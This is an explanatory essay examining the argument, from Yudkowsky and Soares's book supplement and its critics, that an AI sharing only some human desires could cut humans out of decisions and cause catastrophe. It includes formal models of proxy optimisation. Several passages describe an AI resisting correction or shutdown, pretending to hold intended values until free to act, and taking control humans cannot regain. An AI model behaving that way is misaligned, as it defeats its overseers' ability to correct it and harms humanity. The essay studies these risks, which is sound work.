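# Why an agent that shares some human desires could still exclude humans from decisions and cause a catastrophe

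## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Popular accounts of the danger from AI usually feature a machine whose goals have nothing in common with human ones, but one argument in the field concerns an AI with many human desires, though not all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, think such an AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to bring about a partly good future. Their view runs against the natural expectation that the future would be good roughly in proportion to how much the AI's desires overlap with ours.

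*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would very probably kill everyone. The argument about shared desires is in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They write that creatures that have some human desires while "missing at least one crucial desire" would "still likely produce catastrophic outcomes" once they had enough technology to get exactly what they want and enough skill to cut humans out of the decisions.

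Their example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so makes the same "best" day repeat forever. They do not expect this to happen, because they think engineers skilled enough to instil everything except novelty would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI from acting before the job was finished. They also do not claim that an AI's values must be perfect or that nobody should ever try. They accept that builders could in principle skip the list of human values and aim an AI at whatever humans are trying to do, but they doubt that present training methods, which shape an AI's goals only indirectly, could achieve this.

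In the novelty case, an AI has everything right except that it lacks the desire for novelty. If that AI still spoils the future, an AI that lacks many desires should do no better. This inference is reasonable but not airtight, because the danger depends on which desires are missing as well as how many. An agent that lacked the desire for novelty and also had no interest in anything outside its own laboratory would probably be less dangerous than one that lacked only the desire for novelty.

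Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent shares some human desires but lacks, or has in a distorted form, at least one that is crucial to a good future.
2. The agent can bring about almost exactly the outcome it prefers.
3. Humans can no longer veto the agent's decisions or correct the agent.
4. The outcome is therefore probably catastrophic by human standards.

Steps 2 and 3 are conditions, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce with the word "once". The argument does not establish that any agent will meet them. They stipulate step 1 in the novelty case and predict it when they apply the argument to real AI. A reader can therefore accept the inference and still expect no catastrophe, by denying that anyone will build an agent that fits the first three steps.

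Critics of the book have mostly questioned those conditions. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The first bears on step 1 and the other two on steps 2 and 3. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that the book barely defends its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. If that premise is false, there may be no agent of the kind the argument describes.

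The argument also leaves a link between steps 3 and 4 unstated. Something an agent does not care about could still survive, by luck or because the agent finds it useful. Yudkowsky and Soares close this gap by claiming that flourishing people are almost never the most efficient means to an end, so that people will flourish only if the agent wants exactly that.

### The vocabulary

An *optimiser* is anything that steers the world towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. A thermostat is a weak optimiser. If someone opens a window in January, it runs the heating until the room is warm again. In *The Road to Wanting*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares find "wantlike" behaviour in thermostats and amoebas but not in rocks. A rock that lodges behind a tree while rolling downhill stays there.

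A *desire* is whatever makes an agent steer towards some outcomes over others, whether or not the agent feels anything. *Resources for Chapter 3* of the supplement explains that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it wants it, by adapting to circumstances and working around obstacles. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. Nobody can judge how competently either of them orders without knowing which pizza they wanted.

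A *utility function* is a rule that gives each state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. A flat-hunter who awards points for light, rent and distance from work is using a crude one. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the score of each by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ a state that might result from it, $p(s \mid a)$ the probability of that state given the action, and $U(s)$ its score. A flat with even chances of turning out to be a 9 or a 3 has an expected score of 6, so a flat-hunter who follows the rule prefers one that is sure to be a 7. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. The theorem doesn't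 limit which outcomes the function can rank highly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that real AIs contain a utility function that programmers could read and edit. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, they compare the utility function to the perfectly smooth slopes in physics exercises.

Some critics think the idealisation misleads. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, holds that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he describes human values as many separate selectors, often inconsistent, that keep one another from extremes. If capable AIs also have values like this, step 2 will fit them less well, because they will not pursue a single best outcome. The theorem does suggest a pressure towards consistency, since an agent with inconsistent preferences passes up gains that a consistent one would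 collect. How far greater capability would resolve such conflicts is an open question.

A *proxy* is a goal that stands in for what people want and matches it only in part. An exam mark is a decent proxy for understanding as long as not much depends on it. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. In Heylighen's classroom example, teachers teach to the test, working to raise scores on a particular exam at the expense of understanding. Proxies are one way for an agent to arrive at step 1, because training can reward the proxy and leave the agent with a distorted version of the desire its makers intended.

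Step 2 depends on the agent's *option space*, the set of outcomes it can bring about. A man who wants quiet buys earplugs when he is a tenant, but as mayor he can close the road to traffic, and as dictator he can empty the town. His desire stays the same, yet neighbours who knew him as a tenant would have learned little about what he would do as dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AIs that behave humanely in training, where they have few options.

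*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and freedom from interference. For example, someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world might both start by saving money. Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which states that some instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is one reason to think that step 3 could come true without any ill will on the agent's part. However, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of the claim do not establish a version strong enough to support the fear of extinction.

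*Corrigibility* is an agent's willingness to let humans correct, change or stop it. A junior cook is corrigible if he takes the pan off the heat when the head chef tells him to, even though he is sure the sauce needs another minute. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues named this research problem in a 2014 paper. A reliably corrigible agent would block the argument at step 3, whatever its desires lacked, as long as the humans in charge noticed the trouble and used their power to intervene. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they doubt that current methods could produce such an agent, because most goals are easier to reach if nobody is allowed to change them.

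### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone would not lead an agent to notice what its desires lacked and correct them. In Bostrom's wording, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

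Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis is only about planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan brilliantly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

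Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality* with the example of tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently, even if they found the cubes dull. The same reasoning finds the best way to make cubes whether they pay for food or are wanted for their own sake. So there could be a mind that acts on this reasoning with no purpose beyond making cubes. Such a mind might get top marks on an ethics exam, since it could calculate which action is most moral, but the answer would not influence what it did.

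They also argue that predictors come to agree as they improve, because they are all predicting the same world and their mistakes show up when events turn out differently. No comparable test exists for which outcomes a mind should pursue. Developers can therefore train an AI to be more accurate without bringing its desires any closer to theirs.

None of this shows that an AI with bad goals is likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also states that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares base their view of the likelihood on a separate claim, that current training methods favour complex, strange and unintended preferences.

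Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. He says that most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to continue their texts picks up their values along with their knowledge. In his example, a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will produce something like "morally wrong", because the alternatives are very improbable.

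This fails as a refutation because a model that acquires knowledge and values together is only one of many possible agents. It is stronger as evidence about step 1. If Heylighen is right, the AIs that companies actually build will start with a broad range of human values, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But such an AI is still the agent that step 1 describes if its values lack something crucial, and its ability to write fluent moral sentences doesn't show whether they do.

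### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

Step 4 could mean that every human dies, that humans survive without control over their future, or that the future lacks most of the value it could have had. The steps support some of these outcomes better than others.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and they think the most likely route is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources. But in the novelty case, nobody has to die. An AI with every human value except one would want living people around and would presumably keep them, inside their endlessly repeated day. The argument leads to extinction only if the agent's desires leave out living humans altogether, or if it gains something from their deaths that outweighs whatever care it has. One commenter on Soares's essay *But why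 would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. The commenter puts the chance that a takeover (an AI's gaining control that humans can no longer win back) would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%, partly because very rapid industrial growth could destroy the human habitat as a side effect. These are guesses, but they show that someone can take the danger of a takeover seriously and still doubt that it means extinction.

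If survival without control already counts as a catastrophe, step 4 follows from step 3 almost by definition, and the missing desire hardly matters. The harder question is then why losing control would be so bad. The agent's desires matter here, since being overruled by something that wanted exactly what humans want might not be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and another that lets people change but keeps nudging them towards its own odd preferences. This kind of catastrophe can be hard to separate from extinction. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints parts of the supplement, MIRI regards some outcomes in which an AI copies people into computers by force, or distorts what they want, as "like death".

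The argument fits the third meaning best. It requires only that the agent's preferred outcome be worth far less, by human standards, than the best achievable one, even if the agent kills nobody. This gap in worth depends on value fragility, the claim that slightly different values, when strongly optimised, lead to outcomes of very different worth. Whether the loss counts as a catastrophe also depends on how much weight a person gives to a future that never happens. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today could think that a small, safe, happy human enclave is no catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had hoped that humans would fill the stars, say that leaving humanity a billionth of the universe would be "a cosmic-scale tragedy".

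## What it means to share human desires only in part

An agent is partially aligned if its desires overlap with human desires but do not match them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give examples that cover at least four different kinds of partial alignment, which lead to different futures. They reject the single scale that the term suggests, which runs from a paperclip maker to a perfectly humane agent, with agents in between that do humans a moderate amount of good.

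The simplest is that a desire is missing, as in the novelty case.

An agent's other desires can also distort a desire it shares with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that comes to want some of its useful habits for their own sake, much as humans have, and so develops something like curiosity and conservationism. Onlookers might call these drives humane. But if unconstrained, the AI might devote resources to its odd version of curiosity with nobody conscious to enjoy the discoveries. It might also preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its own preferences. They point out that even keen conservationists might edit nature if they could, starting with the mosquitoes that kill children.

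Some agents behave humanely only in familiar conditions. They can have any desires that happened to produce decent behaviour in the situations they met in training. They need not be pretending. A small child who has learned to hug calm dogs, and has never met any other kind, gets on well with dogs until he meets a frightened one.

Or an agent may have all the human desires, undistorted, but give them very little weight. Suppose an AI wants above all to prove theorems, and has a complete set of human values that counts for a millionth as much. If it gets all the theorems it wants, its human values will decide what it does with the remaining resources.

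Sharing some human desires can be expected to give humans a partial share of the future only if the agent has every human value intact and merely gives those values little weight. People who expect a partly aligned AI to leave humans a modest but pleasant corner of the world are assuming this, usually without noticing. Even then, the AI would have to direct its limited concern at the right things. Real agents could also combine several of these faults, for instance by having a distorted desire that also carries little weight.

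### What a good record shows

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against concluding that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. All four kinds of agent could act nicely that often.

Suppose each agent runs a clinic's appointments desk for a year. The agent with no liking for novelty does well, because patients want convenient slots and the job doesn't involve planning the distant future. The agent with the distorted conservationism keeps patients with their current doctors, which looks considerate. The agent that is humane only in familiar conditions behaves humanely, because conditions stay familiar all year. The agent with a faint care for people is kind whenever kindness doesn't conflict with something it wants more, and such conflicts rarely arise at an appointments desk.

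If $R$ is the record and $A$ and $B$ are any two of these agents, the rule for updating on evidence is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Either agent would probably have produced the record, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds between them barely change. The record does make it less likely that the agent is openly indifferent to people.

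The other 5 percent may be more informative. If the AI is unkind mainly when kindness would require giving up something else it wants, it probably cares little about people relative to its other goals. If it goes wrong mainly during floods and strikes, its decency probably depends on familiar conditions. But a missing desire for novelty might cause no failures until the AI had the power to arrange people's whole lives.

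Some pessimists may discount good behaviour too much. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment treat bad behaviour in new conditions as evidence that the problem is hard, but do not treat good behaviour in new conditions as evidence that it is easier. He is right that the inference has to work in both directions. An agent that is humane only in familiar conditions would tend not to behave well in conditions unlike training, so good behaviour there is evidence that an AI is not such an agent. It is weaker evidence that the AI is not missing some human desire, because a new kind of task still seldom gives an AI the power to remake the world. Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply similarly that the generalisation they care about most is of a different kind.

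### An agent that never gets bored

Yudkowsky made the classic case about missing desires in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, available on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. The claim applies to whatever steers the future, whether or not it is an AI.

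He would be happy with a future that wasn't full of humans, such as a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he thinks the wish for such a civilisation is itself a human value, so the civilisation will exist only if something with that value works to create it.

In this essay's novelty case, the mind lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It looks for the best experience it can create, finds one, and repeats it forever, because the billionth repetition is worth as much to it as the first and anything different would be worth less. A human would want a change the next day, because repetition makes an experience worth less to humans.

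Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. Trying new things is useful only up to a point, so an agent seeking good results should explore until more searching is unlikely to be worthwhile, then stick with the best option it has found. Humans keep wanting novelty after that point, which he attributes to the particular way they evolved. He later rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share this trait as medium, and the chance that a paperclip-maximising AI would share it as low.

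Two other examples have the same structure. One mind pursues the feelings humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this second mind is possible.

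"Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, though more than one possible blow would. He does not say how many losses would destroy all value or give a test that separates them from those that would not.

Losing one value could remove some of a future's worth or all of it, depending on how the values combine. As an illustration made for this report, suppose a future's worth depends on five things, each scored from 0 to 1, and one future scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Its worth is 0.8 if the scores are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied. Consciousness seems to work like a factor in a product, because it is hard to see what a world could be worth if nobody in it experienced anything. Humour seems more like a term in an average, because a world without jokes would be poorer but still well worth having.

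The effect of losing boredom is harder to judge. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, might see nothing wrong with repeating one perfect experience for ever. Most people would disagree, but they could still think the repetition had some value. *Value is Fragile* does not settle this, and Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts. But the essay makes it plausible that losing one desire can remove far more value than that desire's apparent share of human value.

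### When a slight difference is harmless

Carlsmith accepts value fragility for agents that optimise extremely hard for long-term goals. He had examined the idea more closely in 2024 and separated two claims that are easy to confuse.

He defines value fragility as a claim about two agents whose values still differ slightly after both have thought them through. If one of them optimises the future very intensely for its own values, the result will by default be worth little to the other. The second claim is that minds which start out slightly different will still hold at least somewhat different values after they reflect.

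Either claim could be true without the other. Many slightly different minds might reach the same values after reflection, so their initial differences would do no harm even if small differences in their final values would be ruinous. Or their values might still differ after reflection, but each mind would be happy enough in the future that another built. A small difference between two minds leads by default to a future that one of them finds nearly worthless only if both claims hold.

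Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about reflection is false, at least in its extreme form, because small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values after reflecting. This would help with an AI only if it reflected in a sufficiently human way and then acted on the result. Reflection might correct an AI's distorted form of curiosity, but the AI might equally decide to keep it. And if an AI fills the world with paperclips, humans are no better off because it would have preferred something else after more thought.

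He also gives counterexamples to value fragility itself. In one, a modest agent wants to make at least one paperclip and a maximiser wants to make as many as possible. The modest agent would be satisfied with the maximiser's world, but the maximiser would see little value in a world with only one paperclip. So a difference in values can be disastrous for one side and harmless for the other. Humans resemble the modest agent in some ways, since a good life needs only a tiny part of a galaxy. But the modest agent is satisfied because the maximiser makes what it wants anyway. A missing desire is harmless in this way only if the agent's other desires happen to supply what is missing, and a paperclip maximiser would not supply the homes and friends that humans want.

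Values concerned mainly with preventing bad things are another exception. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or bare rock, because neither can suffer. To them, an AI with no desire for novelty or beauty would not be a great threat. They would worry more about an AI with distorted desires, because if it kept humans in an edited form, it might also keep them in pain. But most people want much more from the future than an absence of suffering.

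The strongest counterexample to the argument is an agent that values others getting what they want. Such an agent can lack a human desire and still satisfy it in others. For example, even if it has no taste for novelty itself, it will provide novelty to the people around it who do.

This also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored. Such a mind would presumably care what other people want, and anyone living in its endlessly repeated day would soon ask for a change. The example works only if the mind also lacks this care, or if it fills the future with beings who never get bored. An agent that lacks only one specific desire is therefore less dangerous than it first appears, as long as it still cares strongly about what others want in general.

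Carlsmith attaches conditions to this hope. The agent must care enough about others to change what it does, since someone can wish ants well and still build a road over their nest. Giving the others what they want must not require the agent to give up too much. The agent must also know how to help, and must not mix its own preferences into the help it gives. Yudkowsky and Soares particularly doubt that the last condition would be met, because they think an AI's other preferences would probably distort any single preference it had for human freedom. The counterexample therefore applies much better to a missing desire than to a distorted one.

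### Values learned from examples

Carlsmith worries that paperclips are a misleading example of a *slight* difference. An AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would be a better example, and it is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before it behaved differently from one that had the ideas right. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) bases an objection on how AIs now acquire their ideas.

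She reads Yudkowsky's examples as showing that setting one component of value to zero destroys all of it. We can infer little from this about smaller errors. If five scores are multiplied together, lowering one from 1 to 0 makes the product 0, but lowering it from 1 to 0.9 reduces the product by only a tenth.

She compares human values to faces. A face without a nose looks wrong at once, so one could say that faces are fragile too. Yet computer models trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, though she did once see one produce a face of neon green goo. She suggests that someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009. She also finds it hard to describe a set of values that is close enough to human values to result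 from training and yet would be a disaster. She asks whether it would be one that rated satisfaction slightly too high compared with joy.

This objection is strong when the worry is that an AI will lack some human desire. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing is unlikely to have missed that people get bored. But an AI can know about a desire without having it, so the objection also assumes that training instils values about as accurately as it instils knowledge.

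Part of Grace's optimism has a mathematical basis. Let $U$ be the true human utility function and $U'$ the one that the agent has learned, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state. If $s'$ is the state the agent likes best and $s^*$ is the state that is really best, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the agent gives $s'$ its highest score. If an agent's scores on a scale of 0 to 100 are never wrong by more than one point, it will choose a state within two points of the best, however hard it optimises.

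The weak point is the phrase "in any state", because we can check the scores only in states that come up in training or tests. An agent that is humane only in familiar conditions has accurate scores there but badly wrong ones elsewhere, and success with ordinary faces doesn't rule that out.

Soares replied briefly to Grace that he would take notice when the image that is supposedly the most face-like of all looks human. Face generators produce typical examples of what they have learned, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. When people search for the image that most strongly activates part of a recognition system, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns.

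Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a model like that. If someone asks a face generator for its most typical face, it produces an ordinary one. They also doubted that agents choose plans by maximising the response of their own concepts. A person who wants friends, for example, does not look for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendship.

Typical examples are of limited use to anyone who wants an AI to do better than them, since the most probable essay, for instance, is not the best one. A similar trade-off appears on a small scale in some planning systems, where giving more influence to the part that scores outcomes produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Soares's reply therefore applies to an agent that searches for its top-scoring outcome, as step 2 of the argument requires, but has much less force against an AI that mostly does what a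 decent person would typically do.

Faces are also unusually easy to judge, and people are much worse at recognising a good future. Some plans would look wonderful to humans, and to a model trained on human judgements, but would turn out to be terrible. A model could therefore copy those judgements perfectly and still end up with a distorted version of what people care about.

It is also unclear what "close" means, because two sets of values that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in the AI's internal representation, and vice versa. Some of Grace's critics say that a prediction that the match will be good is useless for safety until somebody can check it. They compare her side to an engineer who plans the world's longest bridge by relying on the record of shorter ones. Her defenders reply that whether learned values will be close is a separate question from whether anyone can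 prove it, and that the first question matters for deciding what to work on.

Grace herself makes one large exception, for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Training might produce such an AI by accident. Its real values could be almost anything, because the pretence would satisfy the training process regardless of what they were. The AI would have an excellent record in familiar conditions, but Grace accepts that its values would probably be too far from human values to be safe.

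Carlsmith is less alarmed than Yudkowsky and Soares, and his reason holds even if AIs learn rather strange values. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and should avoid building ones that steer the long-term future according to their own values. Above all, an AI that follows instructions safely needs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. An image classifier can sort photographs of cats in a somewhat inhuman way and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, he argues, an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power need not be ones a human would recognise, as long as it does refuse in the situations it actually meets.

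## When optimising an incomplete goal destroys what it leaves out

An agent with no interest in forests might leave them alone as long as it has no use for the land or the timber. Once it has a use for either, sparing a forest means giving up something it wants, and it has no desire that would make the sacrifice worthwhile.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model to find out when it is harmful to optimise a goal that covers only some of the things people care about.

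### A shared budget

In the model, a human wants a better world but can change it only through a robot. The human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, so a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ numbers. The human's utility $U(s)$ and the cost $c(s)$ both rise whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A state is possible only if $c(s) \le 0$, so at some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

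The human cannot list everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the budget allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot behaves.

Their example is a system that recommends content to a platform's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, and the designers settle on A + B as the system's goal.

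Suppose the platform starts at A = 2, B = 4, C = 6 and D = 6, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is 18. The squares add up to 92, so a little of the budget is left. The system uses the remainder and evens out A and B, which raises utility to about 19.5. After that, it can raise its proxy only by taking resources away from diversity and well-being. The table follows one possible path, in which the system cuts the two equally.

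| A and B | C and D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 each | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 6.40 each | 3 each | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible state has all four attributes at 5. A system with the complete goal would stop there, but this one continues, and its last trades are the most harmful for what they gain. When A and B are at 7 and C and D are at 1, removing the remaining diversity and well-being means people lose 2 units while the proxy gains only 0.14. The system still does this because its goal omits C and D. A designer who checked the results early would have seen the proxy and utility rising together.

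The damage comes from moving resources away from the attributes the goal leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this by requiring the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In the example, the system would stop at 19.5 with diversity and well-being unchanged. However, they concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

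### The two theorems

The first theorem applies when the robot's proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the final state $s^*$ still had some diversity left above the floor. The robot could remove a small amount $\varepsilon$ of it and spend the savings on a small amount $\delta$ of extra revenue:

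$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_C + \delta\, e_A$$

Here $e_C$ and $e_A$ stand for one unit of diversity and one unit of revenue. The new state fits the budget and has a higher proxy score, so the robot would not have stopped at $s^*$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is unsurprising and may not even be bad. Whether it is bad depends on how much people lose when an attribute falls to its minimum. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which that loss has no limit.

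The main condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of affordable states worth at least $u$ is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worth less than $u$. When this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however terrible, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below it, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that this guarantee fails if the condition does not hold.

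In the proof, the set of states worth at least $u$ is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score among them. But if an unmentioned attribute can fall further, the robot can beat that score with the same trade as before, by lowering the attribute and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. The highest proxy scores therefore lie among states worth less than $u$, and a robot that keeps improving its proxy ends up there. To prove the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the condition fails and construct a proxy that the robot can raise to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

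The recommender example cannot show an unlimited loss, because its attributes stop at zero. *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, contains a simpler case that can be adapted to show one. People care about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Utility is $x + y$, and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An agent that pursues only happiness reduces beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and utility both reach about 4.25. If the floor is −100, utility falls to about −96, while happiness rises by less than 0.08, because beauty at 0 uses only 1 of the 20 units in the budget.

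In both examples, a unit of resources spent on an attribute adds more utility when people have less of that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources needed. In the recommender example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. With revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, a little more spending on diversity therefore adds seven times as much utility as the same spending on revenue. The second theorem's main condition holds if, among other things, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases. This is probably true of many things people care about, since a tenth coat is worth less than a first.

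### How far the theorems reach

Neth argues that the case should not rest on compactness, which is too weak to guarantee harm in an actual case because the floors may be too high. In his example with a floor of 0, suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 2. Utility begins at 4, and the agent that pursues only happiness raises it to 4.25. An agent that valued both could have raised it to 6.64, but people are still better off than they were.

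The condition is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute that the proxy leaves out starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The recommender example meets this condition, because the best possible state with no diversity is worth about 17.3 and the platform started at 18.

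This is a better foundation for the argument about partly shared desires because it needs only a ranking of states, not unlimited losses. It also shows that people need to ask how bad the world would be with a particular attribute at its lowest possible level. The number of people alive can't fall below zero, for example, but reaching zero would still be a catastrophe.

The theorems are limited in two ways. They describe the end of the process but not how long it takes, so an agent could do good for years before it did harm. They also assume that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. But something an agent does not value may help it get what it does value. For example, a platform with miserable users may lose them, and then its advertisers. If the recommender needed contented users to earn revenue, it would preserve some well-being for that reason alone. Yudkowsky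 and Soares claim that flourishing people are almost never the most efficient means to an end. The model in effect assumes this, so anyone who rejects the claim has grounds to reject the model's conclusion too.

### When values multiply

The recommender leaves people with a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20, or 71 percent. That is a serious loss but hardly a catastrophe. The loss is limited because utility is a sum, so high revenue can make up for a lack of well-being.

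Suppose instead that utility is A × B × C × D. It starts at 288 and could reach at most 625. The agent behaves as before because its goal is still A + B, but now utility falls to 0. The sharpest drop comes late, from 369 when diversity and well-being are at 3 to 49 when they are at 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin their paper with King Midas, whose touch turned his food to gold. He starved because no amount of gold could make up for having nothing to eat.

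A product of this kind never falls below zero, so the second theorem does not cover it. The first theorem does, because Neth observes that its proof requires only that the proxy rise with each attribute it includes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that on many ethical views the value of the future behaves at least roughly like a product of several factors. A future full of happy, free clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity, and so might a future with a great variety of happy people who had been engineered to be drones. They use "eutopia" for a future with at least 90 percent of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. To make such percentages meaningful, they define value through gambles. A eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between eutopia and extinction would be better than the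 other future for certain.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures correspond to five factors, whose expected product is only about 0.03 even though each factor averages 0.5. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, which is only about 7 percent of the value of a future better than 99.9 percent of them (about 0.48).

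The model assigns the factors at random, whereas an agent with most human desires would raise most of them on purpose. But if that agent neglected even one factor, it would still produce a poor future, however well it did on the others, as with the five scores in the previous section.

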